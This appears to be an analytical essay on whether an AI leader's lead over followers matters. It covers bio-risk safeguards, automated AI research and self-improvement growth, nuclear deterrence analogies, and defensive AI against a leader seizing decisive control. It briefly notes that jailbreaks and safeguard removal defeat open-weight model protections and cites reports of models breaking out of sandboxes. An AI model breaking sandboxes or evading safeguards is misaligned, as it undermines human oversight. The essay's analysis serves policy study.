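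thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but wants Anthropic to say what result would have triggered the threshold. In a review of the same judgement about Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR points out how much Anthropic relies on tests run with people. Such tests come closer to real use than a quiz does, but they are slow and involve few participants, so a sudden improvement between two models could be easy to miss.

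### Safeguards on closed and open-weight models

A leader that can't offset a dangerous capability can still refuse to share it. Fable 5.2, the widely available version of Mythos 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to the older Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Life scientists can apply for access to the less restricted version. Blocking these tasks hinders legitimate research, so Anthropic has tried to block fewer of them. The company says Fable 5.2 blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor, with equally robust safeguards.

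CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in September it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. If this is right, some people who seek such help are trained scientists, and a trial with novices is a poor guide to how much AI would help them.

These controls don't extend to a follower's open-weight model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than other Chinese models. Published jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around safeguards, often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

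CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A confident wrong answer would therefore count as a safeguard failure even if it misled an attacker. But CAISI tested only what users could get by prompting. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so a determined user could extract at least as much as the tests found.

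GLM-5.2 is newer than every model in the trial and probably more capable in general, although nobody has shown that it would help novices more in a laboratory. If open-weight models follow Anthropic's as quickly in biology as they have in hacking, the safeguards on a closed model will delay an attacker by months, until a comparable open-weight model is available.

### Skills, materials and broad defences

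The strongest reason to doubt that AI models are close to enabling such attacks is that laboratory work requires tacit skill as well as knowledge, and people learn tacit skill by practice and struggle to put it into words. In the trial, about 94% of participants failed to complete the core tasks even though they had a stocked laboratory, eight weeks and unlimited attempts. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

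A real attacker would face obstacles that Hong and colleagues left out, including getting the materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project. The attacker would also have to avoid detection. If one of these obstacles stops nearly everyone, a more knowledgeable model changes little. This argument is weaker for trained scientists, who already have some of the skills and may have a laboratory.

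Even without the best AI, governments can make the obstacles to building biological weapons harder to overcome. One example is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check whether an order contains a dangerous sequence and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Screening works best if every supplier takes part, which depends far more on regulation and international cooperation than on compute.

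Other defences work after a release and against many biological agents. Ventilation and air filters remove airborne particles whether or not anyone has identified the pathogen. Routine testing of wastewater and patients can reveal an outbreak earlier, which gives people more time to isolate and doctors more time to respond.

Such defences also have a fixed threshold. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If cleaner air prevents 40% of those infections, the number falls to 1.8 and the outbreak still grows. If early detection and isolation also prevent half of the remaining infections, it falls to 0.9. Below one, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. A rival's better model doesn't change how much transmission the defender has to prevent unless it helps somebody make a more contagious agent.

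Broad defences also come closer to meeting Garfinkel and Dafoe's conditions. Diseases spread from person to person in only a few ways, and it may be feasible to protect against each, whereas a defender can't prepare a vaccine for every possible pathogen. But the 40% and 50% in the example are optimistic for many places, and cleaner air would do little against an agent that doesn't spread through the air.

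The main difficulty is that installing better ventilation in a country's schools, hospitals and offices takes years, while open-weight models have trailed the leading models in hacking by three to eight months. If a government waits to start until a leading model crosses a biological threshold, it will probably still be in the early stages of this work when an open-weight model crosses it too.

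## Automated AI research: a threshold that can widen the lead

A model that can do AI research might help its developer build a better model next year, unlike one that can only write exploits or advise on laboratory work. The first developer to automate its research could find better algorithms sooner, use them to build a better AI researcher, and repeat the process while its rivals still rely on people.

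The lag formula in the second section assumed that efficiency improves at the same constant rate for the leader and the follower. Automated AI research can break that assumption, because the leader's rate can rise and the leader can keep its gains secret. When the follower crosses the threshold also matters more than it would for other capabilities, because the follower's own progress can speed up from then on.

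### Three kinds of growth

Let *S* be software quality, meaning how much useful work a developer's AI software gets out of a fixed amount of compute. Suppose that it improves at the rate

*S*′ = *cS*^φ

Here *c* stands for the developer's other resources, such as staff and chips, and φ measures how strongly better software speeds up further improvement. If φ is 1, doubling *S* doubles the rate of improvement, so *S* grows by the same percentage every month. As *S* rises, that percentage falls if φ is below 1 and increases if φ is above 1.

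*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls growth with φ above 1 "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if the developer adds no researchers or chips.

Suppose the follower crosses the threshold six months after the leader and then repeats the leader's path exactly. Suppose also that the leader's software quality initially doubles every four months. The table shows how many times better the leader's software is than the follower's.

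| Time since the leader crossed | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 24 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 56 |

At φ = 1, six months is always one and a half doublings, so the ratio stays at 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The ratio shrinks towards 1 if φ is below 1 and grows without limit if φ is above 1. At φ = 1.2, the formula gives the leader infinitely good software after 29 months. Real growth would have to slow before then, but the leader's advantage could become very large first.

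The follower still reaches every fixed level of quality six months after the leader, whatever the value of φ. At φ = 1.2, the follower's software at 24 months is 133 times as good as when it crossed the threshold, a level the leader reached at 18 months. Anyone worried about the follower reaching that level has six months to prepare after the leader reaches it, just as they would at φ = 0.5. But in a direct contest at 24 months, the leader's software would be 56 times as good as the follower's.

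### What determines φ

Cunningham and colleagues split φ into two parts. The first is the effect of past discoveries on new ones, which in traditional industries is well below 1 because new ideas become harder to find. The second is a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of its two effects.

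For example, if the first part is 0.5 and the loop adds 0.3, φ is 0.8 and percentage growth gradually slows. If AI becomes better at research and the loop adds 0.6, φ rises to 1.1 and progress accelerates by itself.

Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought approach the same question through the returns to software research, meaning the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each doubling of software quality then doubles the research effort, because the same chips do twice as much work. Each doubling of quality takes less time than the one before if returns are above one, and more time if they are below one.

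The historical record doesn't settle whether AI will reach this threshold. Cunningham and colleagues cite Eth and Davidson (2025) among the studies that found past software progress too weak to sustain an acceleration without further feedback. A later theory by Davidson and colleagues includes economic feedback, in which AI raises output and the extra income pays for more chips. The effects of separate feedback loops add up, so loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration alone can do so together.

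Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated how close AI progress was in September 2026 to becoming self-sustaining. They used Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Under their model, progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since developers introduced coding agents. Over ten points, 9% would multiply research productivity by 2.4, while 15% would multiply it by 4.0.

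By this estimate, φ was still below 1. The researchers stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain, and they think the 9% figure has been rising.

### Compute and other bottlenecks

AI may speed up some parts of research much more than others. Suppose that half the time on a project goes into writing code and half into waiting for training runs. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project goes only 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double the speed. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law.

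As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human code review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A better model might eventually review code too, but it can't replace the chips needed to test a new algorithm.

A shortage of compute can hold back research because researchers need chips to run experiments, to run the AI agents that help them, and to train the final model. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the feedback loop weakens if better AI and more experiments are strong complements, meaning that each is worth little without the other. They add that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute, and that shortages of power or capital may slow the growth in compute.

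A compute bottleneck lowers φ, which makes a runaway lead less likely. But it also lowers the follower's *c*, because the follower has fewer chips for research and can't simply repeat the leader's path.

If *c* rises with the square root of research compute, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute takes 3.2 times as long to make each improvement. At φ = 1, the leader's software doubles in quality every four months and the follower's every 12.6 months. The leader's software becomes eight times as good in a year. The follower, which crossed the threshold six months later, reaches that level in month 44, so its lag grows from six months to 32. After two years, the leader's software is 24 times as good as the follower's, compared with 2.8 times if the follower had improved as fast as the leader.

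The ratio now settles at 10 even at φ = 0.5, where it would otherwise shrink towards 1. The example uses an invented value, the square root, and leaves out anything the follower learns from the leader. It shows that a permanent shortage of research compute can hold a follower back more than a single six-month delay.

### How much research AI already does

Nobody has publicly shown that AI can do AI research from start to finish without people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

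By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human time. That ratio measures activity rather than results. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Agents also did very little high-level planning. Experiments per researcher were at their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025, but OpenAI's compute had also grown, so agents probably don't explain the whole increase.

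Anthropic rates AI involvement on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic describes this as work that Claude "leads". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work reached AL5.

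Epoch AI designed the scale, but Anthropic rated itself on it, using Slack messages and other internal records. The share of tasks that AI leads also gives little information about which tasks they are. If people still do the few tasks that determine whether a project succeeds, progress may speed up much less than the index suggests.

### Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company will consider it met when two conditions hold. Anthropic must observe or expect its models to improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI rather than from more compute or other inputs.

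In August, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It then invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine the question. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff.

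METR found that Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An earlier estimate of 1.7, which Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model, left out the newest data. The 1.9 result depends partly on three models that Anthropic trained between July and October and had not released, so outsiders who see only public models may notice an acceleration late.

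METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It estimated that about 80% of it came from using AI in research. On a simple reading, AI alone would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

These figures should be treated cautiously. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered a range of 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on harder ones, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

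Staff opinions are even weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey and argued that the company had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all the research.

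Figures on code are harder to dismiss but difficult to interpret. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026), writing in a personal capacity, argues that this means each researcher's output has more than doubled, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

Anthropic has since changed its assessment. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one covered only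 that model.

Progress could double in speed once and then continue at the new rate, without self-sustaining acceleration, particularly if it still depends on buying more chips every year. The finding therefore doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that φ was below 1.

Cotra concludes that if the acceleration did compound, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but had no part in its assessment. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, though it was not confident in that conclusion. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also getting harder.

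### Does a compute lead compound?

Anthropic argues in its May policy paper that a "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". A developer with more chips can run more experiments, so it finds more algorithmic improvements, and each improvement makes its chips more productive. As AI does more of the research, Anthropic expects this loop to speed up and give the leader a durable advantage.

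The argument becomes stronger as AI replaces human researchers. DeepSeek could make up for some of its shortage of chips with very good engineers. If AI agents do most of the engineering, progress depends less on talent and more on how many agents a company can run. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform alone. A follower with a tenth of the inference compute could run about 3,000 equally demanding agents.

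Chinese developers also describe compute as their main constraint. DeepSeek's chief executive said that bans on chip shipments, not money, were the company's problem. But such statements don't show how much faster DeepSeek's research would have gone with more chips, and companies that want chips have a reason to stress the shortage.

There is also good evidence against a lead that keeps compounding. Chinese models were about eight months behind in April 2026 on CAISI's measure, much the same as Amodei's estimate for the end of 2024. METR dates Anthropic's acceleration to October 2025. If that acceleration were already producing a runaway lead, the gap might have begun to widen by April 2026. However, CAISI compared only public models, and the gap between internal models could have grown.

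A follower can get the same accelerator in several ways, the simplest of which is to buy it. Anthropic complains in its own paper that Chinese developers use American models to speed up their research, and names continued access to those models as one reason China might approach parity. The median researcher at OpenAI uses a little over $600 of AI a day at the company's public prices. A follower with 200 researchers could match that usage for about $30 million a year, far less than the cost of a leading training run.

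The leader can keep its newest models for itself, as Anthropic did with the three that METR examined. The follower would then have to do its research with an older model until it built a newer one or the leader released one. As long as the follower gets each model after a constant delay, it stays behind by roughly the same amount of time, even if the amount of progress made in that time grows.

Methods can also spread through publications, leaks and employees who change jobs. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the company removed details from METR's report partly to avoid giving others a "roadmap" for going faster. Anthropic evidently believes that rivals could use the information. If a method worked only with Anthropic's level of compute, the company would have less reason to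 hide it from smaller rivals, though it might still want to keep it from OpenAI and Google.

Small developers can also make some discoveries. Sanderson and colleagues think researchers may often identify techniques in small experiments even when the main benefit appears only in large models. A follower could therefore discover a technique that the leader is better able to use.

The leader's security matters more as its methods become more valuable. In Gan's model, most of the follower's initial progress came from learning what the leader already knew. Faster AI research can widen the lead if the leader keeps its methods from leaking, but otherwise the follower can move faster without doing most of the research itself.

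Anthropic has postponed the start of its next major training run by at least six weeks, partly to better protect its model weights, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Amodei also announced a 14-day wait before the company uses each new frontier model for research to improve capabilities, and he wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

Such waits would reduce a lead over anyone who didn't also wait. If each 90-day wait delayed research by the full 90 days, the waits for two generations of models would use up a six-month lead. The real loss would be smaller because researchers could continue working with older models. Tech Trenches also points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the company keeps to its schedule.

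### When the follower's crossing matters more

The follower's crossing matters especially to anyone worried about later thresholds. Suppose a follower is 12 months of ordinary progress away from a model that can carry out a dangerous attack. If automated research doubles the follower's speed, it will have that model in six months. The leader's compute ratio doesn't change that date, although the leader's better models may help people prepare for it.

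Faster progress makes preparation harder even if the lag stays the same. A follower that is eight months behind and speeds up at the same capability level as the leader did will still be eight months behind. If both move twice as fast, those eight months contain 16 months of progress at the old rate. Software owners don't install fixes any faster, nor do builders install ventilation faster, so defenders have to deal with about twice as many new capabilities in the same time.

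Whether automated AI research widens the leader's lead over the follower depends mainly on φ and on how much compute research needs. If φ is below 1 and the follower can buy or copy the leader's methods, the follower largely restores its position when it crosses the threshold. It stays a few months behind, but the difference in software quality shrinks. The leader can still run more copies and train larger models.

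If φ is 1 or more, a follower that crosses the threshold soon after the leader falls less far behind than if it crossed later, but it doesn't catch up. Its constant shortage of research compute makes it take longer to reach every later threshold, and its lag grows. The leader's advantage then matters more than the follower's crossing, particularly if the leader keeps its best models and methods secret.

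Better research software may not bring an equal advantage elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving the efficiency of AI training, from the broad ones that most work in the economy requires. AI could become very good at the narrow ones while improving much less at the broad ones. A leader whose software is 56 times as good by one technical measure might then be only slightly better at designing a drug or defending a network. What it could do to its rivals would also depend on their defenses.

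As of late 2026, the evidence suggests that crossing the threshold would still do much to preserve a follower's position. The best available estimate puts φ below 1, and no published measurement shows Chinese developers falling steadily further behind. But that estimate predates METR's report and excludes the unreleased models that showed Anthropic's acceleration most clearly. If AI's contribution to research keeps rising, a six-month lag that a follower can tolerate now could become much more damaging.

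## Nuclear arsenals: when larger numbers stopped mattering, and when they did not

Nuclear strategists have argued since 1946 about whether a country that can already do enough damage to its rival needs to care how many more weapons the rival has. Some hold that numbers stop mattering beyond a certain point. Others reply that a stronger rival can use its extra weapons and better technology to destroy the weaker country's arsenal before that country can launch it.

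### Brodie's 2,000 bombs

The American strategist Bernard Brodie argued in *The Absolute Weapon*, a 1946 book of essays, that if 2,000 bombs were enough for either side to destroy the other's economy, it would matter relatively little that one side had 2,000 and the other 6,000. The main targets were cities, and a country has only so many large ones. The United States had 92 cities with at least 100,000 people, which together held about 29% of its population. Once an attacker had destroyed cities of that size, each further bomb would add much less damage.

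Brodie also doubted that a superior air force could keep an atomic attacker out. Off Okinawa in 1945, Japan lost more than 4,000 planes in two months but still sank or damaged 253 American warships. Losses on that scale would end an ordinary bombing campaign, which needs the same planes to return repeatedly, but with atomic bombs one plane could destroy most of a city in a single trip.

In *Implications for Military Policy*, another chapter of the book, Brodie (1946) argued that a country that expected retaliation would gain little by striking first, even if it had more bombs and eventually won. A good chance of retaliation, or even the attacker's belief in one, was enough to deter an attack. He concluded that the first task of American security policy was to make sure the country could retaliate.

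A later critique from the Hoover Institution says Brodie's book claims that having 2,000 bombs or 6,000 "makes no difference", and objects that this is true only if neither side does anything to reduce the other's weapons. Brodie's claim was more careful. He wrote that the number of bombs the victim of an attack had would affect its ability to retaliate, and that nobody could know in advance exactly how many were enough. In one of his examples, a country needs 500 bombs to destroy its rival's industry and owns 5,000. It could still destroy that industry if defences stopped nine of every ten bombs, but it would need all 5,000 to do so.

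### Minimum deterrence and China

Minimum deterrence is the view that a small arsenal is enough to prevent an attack, as long as some of it would survive the attack. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz was one of its best-known defenders. Robert Jervis developed a related theory, the nuclear revolution, which holds that once each side can destroy the other whatever the other does, the balance between their arsenals no longer affects important political outcomes. This reasoning has inspired a proposal to deter AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

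Press (2023) explains in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* why nuclear weapons suit a weaker country. They are small enough to hide, each is extremely destructive, and missiles are hard to stop. An attacker has to find nearly all of them, because missing even a few could be catastrophic.

Experts disagree about how likely retaliation has to be to deter an attack. Optimists such as Waltz think a small chance of losing a couple of cities will deter almost any government. Pessimists think retaliation should be practically certain, because deterrence also has to work during a war or against a desperate leader. Press notes that nearly every nuclear-armed government has sided with the pessimists when planning its own forces.

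China was the exception for many years. In the mid-1980s the United States had more than 20,000 warheads and China had fewer than 300 by outside estimates, a ratio of more than 70 to 1. According to Press, China's arsenal was vulnerable to attack, and the Chinese government said it didn't need assured retaliation.

The United States never attacked China's arsenal, as minimum deterrence predicts, but this is weak evidence that the arsenal deterred an attack. The two countries were on fairly good terms for much of that period and shared a rival in the Soviet Union, so the United States had little reason to attack.

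The numerical gap has since narrowed. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, estimates that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from about 600 a year earlier. It puts Russia's stockpile at about 4,400. The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* reports SIPRI's figures for the two largest stockpiles as roughly 3,700 to 4,400 warheads each, which implies that the United States has about 3,700, or about six times as many as China.

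Most nuclear-armed countries still act as if a fairly small arsenal were enough. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, Federation of American Scientists, 2025) reports that no country other than the United States and Russia sees a need for more than a few hundred weapons, although many of the others are adding to their arsenals.

### Counting the weapons that survive

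A retaliatory threat depends on the weapons left after the other side has struck first. An attack on an enemy's nuclear forces, rather than its cities, is called counterforce. If a country has *N* missiles, a first strike destroys a share *k* of them, and missile defence stops a share *d* of the rest, the average number that reach their targets is:

*N* × (1 − *k*) × (1 − *d*)

Suppose a country has 20 missiles and believes that two survivors are enough to deter an attack. A strike that destroys 90% leaves two on average. One that destroys 99% leaves an average of 0.2, so the country would need 200 missiles to expect two survivors. The chances in the table assume that each missile's survival is independent of the others'.

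| Share of 20 missiles destroyed | Average survivors | Chance that at least one survives | Chance that at least one gets through a defence that stops half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 88% | 64% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% | 10% |

The leader can cause this change without adding warheads, because better accuracy or intelligence can raise *k* from 90% to 99%. The follower's 20 missiles then provide much less protection. Optimists and pessimists would disagree about whether those missiles still deter an attack. An optimist would say that no government would accept an 18% chance of losing a city, while a pessimist would worry about a government that expected the war to come anyway.

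Treating each missile's survival as independent of the others' is a strong assumption. If all 20 missiles were on one submarine and the attacker had a 99% chance of sinking it, the average number of survivors would still be 0.2, but the chance that any survived would be only 1%. A country can therefore make it more likely that some missiles survive by dividing the same number among several bases and submarines.

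### How the leader raises the threshold

In *The End of MAD?*, Lieber and Press (2006) argued that the United States was close to "nuclear primacy", the ability to disarm Russia's and China's long-range forces in a first strike. MAD, or mutual assured destruction, is the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing an attack. Their evidence was a simple model of a nuclear exchange. According to a critical reply by Blair and Yali (2006), a surprise American attack in the model completely destroyed either country's retaliatory forces.

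Other critics of Lieber and Press argued that even if the United States could cripple Russia's forces, no foreseeable dispute would be worth the risk of a small retaliatory strike. This is the optimists' position again. A better model of the attack can't settle the disagreement, because it is about how much risk a government would take.

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argued more generally that technology was making it harder for any country to hide and protect its arsenal. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center policy brief based on the article, describes three traditional protections. Countries put missiles in reinforced silos, hide or move them, and build more than an enemy could destroy.

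Better accuracy has weakened the first protection. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. The table applies those figures to 200 silos and again treats each shot as independent.

| Warheads aimed at each silo | Silos left at 1985 accuracy | Silos left at 2017 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 20 |
| 2 | 166 | 2 |
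| 3 | 151 | 0.2 |

The case in the last row was barely possible during the Cold War. Attackers could aim at most two ballistic missile warheads at a target, because the first explosions could destroy any that followed. Press argues that greater accuracy has largely removed this problem. In 1985, two warheads from land-based Minuteman III missiles had about a 79% chance of destroying a silo. The chance is now about 96%, which would reduce the survivors among 200 silos from 42 to 8.

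Accuracy also lets the attacker use smaller weapons. A warhead's destructive radius grows with the cube root of its explosive power, so halving the average miss distance allows a warhead with an eighth of the power to destroy the same target. Smaller warheads would kill fewer civilians, which might make a government more willing to order the attack.

Sensors threaten the second protection, hiding. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Today it would have drones, better radar satellites and ground sensors. Press adds that AI is helping to pick moving launchers out of large amounts of sensor data. Sceptics reply that the side hiding its missiles could use AI equally well to create false signals. Even if they are right, a commander who can't tell which side is winning will have less confidence that the missiles are safe.

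Missile defence matters more after a first strike than before it, because a system that would have no hope of stopping 200 missiles might stop the two that survived. According to Press, new American naval radars are about 35 times as sensitive as earlier ones, so a few ships could cover an area the size of the United States. He doesn't expect such defences to be impenetrable.

These calculations assume that the weapons work as designed and that the attacker knows where the targets are. No country has attempted a large disarming strike, so the percentages come from models. Even at 2017 accuracy, three warheads per silo would leave an 18% chance that at least one of the 200 silos survived.

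### Do larger arsenals win crises?

A country could be safe from a first strike and still have to back down in a confrontation. Political scientists have tried to measure whether a larger arsenal helps in such confrontations, and two studies in the January 2013 issue of the journal *International Organization* reached apparently opposite conclusions.

*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) treats a nuclear crisis as a contest in taking risks. A country with the larger arsenal would expect to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can push the risk higher before backing down. Kroenig examined 52 cases of one nuclear-armed state facing another in a crisis, and used a regression to estimate how an advantage in warheads changed the probability of winning. After he tried to account for conventional military strength, the stakes, and whether a state could retaliate after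 a first strike, the side with more warheads won more often. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter in his later book, also uses 52 cases and reports that states with nuclear superiority were more than ten times as likely to achieve their basic goals.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied more than 200 compellent military threats made between 1918 and 2001. A compellent threat demands that a target change what it is doing, for example by giving up territory, while a deterrent threat only warns it not to start something. Compellent threats from nuclear-armed states succeeded no more often than those from other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann explain that targets have little reason to believe such threats, because nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing territory and using them as punishment would badly damage the attacker's own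 interests.

Kroenig (2013) replied that the two studies measure different things. His compares larger and smaller arsenals when both sides have nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann ask mainly whether having nuclear weapons helps a state make demands, often of countries that have none. Both findings could be true. But Sechser and Fuhrmann's is hard to reconcile with the view that numbers bring general political power, because a nuclear-armed state has the greatest possible numerical advantage over a country with no nuclear weapons.

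Kroenig's result is also fragile. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins and colleagues found that it disappeared under other reasonable choices about how to classify the cases and build the statistical model, and that the original study greatly understated its uncertainty. Fifty-two cases are few, and two opponents in the same crisis don't provide independent evidence, because one side's success is often the other's failure. Who won a crisis can also be a matter of judgement. In 1962, for example, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, but the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey.

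Higgins and colleagues point to an assured second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, rather than to superiority. If they are right, reaching that threshold matters in a crisis, but adding warheads beyond it does not. But their evidence comes from the same small set of crises, so it deserves some of the same caution.

Governments also choose which crises to enter, a problem that more careful statistics may not fix. Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that a state which expects to lose will usually give way early, so the opponents who remain are well matched in commitment and capability. A state with a large arsenal could therefore win many disputes that never become crises and appear in neither dataset. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) adds that crises don't all work the same way, which helps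 explain why the results depend so heavily on the cases and methods a researcher chooses.

### Staying above the threshold

Governments have acted as if their rivals' nuclear advantages mattered. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* cites several studies that found states constantly tried to cancel out a rival's nuclear advantage and to make the rival's forces more vulnerable. These states may have been wrong about how much such advantages mattered, but a country that expects others to keep trying has good reason to protect its own arsenal.

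In 2006, Lieber and Press wrote that Chinese modernisation was progressing at a "glacial pace" and that the balance would keep moving in America's favour. But Kristensen and Korda now estimate that China has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. The US Department of Defense believes that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. China is also developing an early-warning system that could allow it to launch before incoming warheads arrive. Kristensen and Korda think that, once the system works, China would keep a small number of warheads ready to strengthen its ability to retaliate.

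China can benefit from this without matching the American stockpile. An attacker aiming three warheads at every silo would need three more for each silo China built, and it might have to hit empty silos too if it couldn't tell which were loaded. The United States has a little over 1,700 deployed warheads, enough to attack about 570 silos this way if it used them all, leaving none for Russia.

A numerical lead matters here because the leader can use its extra weapons to destroy the follower's. Lieber and Press therefore warn that arms reductions can be dangerous when they cover only nuclear weapons. If a strike destroys 99% of an arsenal, cutting that arsenal from 200 missiles to 100 leaves one surviving missile instead of two, while conventional weapons, sensors and missile defences continue to improve. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired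 in February 2026 without a replacement.

A fixed threshold can therefore neutralise a numerical lead only while the leader cannot remove the follower's capability. The damage needed to deter an attack may stay the same for decades, but the follower needs a larger arsenal to guarantee that damage whenever the leader gets better at finding, hitting or shooting down the follower's missiles.

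## Whether followers' defensive AI can stop a leader from gaining decisive control

China can deter an attack with far fewer warheads than the United States has, as long as enough of its warheads would survive. Some people hope that AI could similarly protect weaker countries and companies, but through defence instead of the threat of retaliation. If a follower's AI can secure its computers, limit the spread of disease and expose attempts to manipulate its officials, even a leader with much better AI might be unable to take control.

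On this view, a leader gains a decisive strategic advantage only if its offence beats the followers' defences. A follower that is far behind could still be safe if good defence requires only a fixed level of capability. But if defence has to keep pace with the leader's offence, making AI cheaper for everyone does not protect the follower.

### How much defence is enough

Suppose the level of defence a follower needs rises with the leader's ability, but only up to a ceiling. A follower that reaches the ceiling is safe however far ahead the leader is. For example, if a program had no exploitable flaws, a better hacker would still find nothing to exploit.

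Now suppose there is no ceiling, and *d* = *L*/*k*, where *k* measures how much easier defence is than attack. The follower is then safe only while the leader is less than *k* times ahead.

In the table, *k* is 5, the leader is always ten times ahead, and shared efficiency gains triple both sides' abilities each year.

| Year | Leader's level | Follower's level | Defence needed, no ceiling | Defence needed, ceiling of 60 |
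|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 300 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 900 | 90 | 180 | 60 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 270 | 540 | 60 |

Without a ceiling, the follower always has half the defence it needs, however much progress both sides make. It becomes safe only by narrowing the gap from tenfold to fivefold. With a ceiling of 60, it becomes safe after about 20 months, so a leader that expects this has a reason to attack before then.

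Defence could also get harder indefinitely, but more slowly than offence improves. If *d* = 2√*L*, the follower again needs 20 at the start, but by the time the leader reaches 400, the follower has the 40 it needs. Shared progress therefore helps a follower whenever the defence it needs grows less than proportionally with the leader's ability.

A follower has to withstand every kind of attack. If it has a 95% chance of withstanding each of ten independent attacks, it has only a 60% chance of withstanding them all. But a leader that wants control over everyone has to defeat every follower. If five followers each have an even chance of holding out, there is a 97% chance that at least one does. This also assumes that the outcomes are independent, which they wouldn't be if all five followers used the same vulnerable software.

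### *AI 2027* and Buterin's reply

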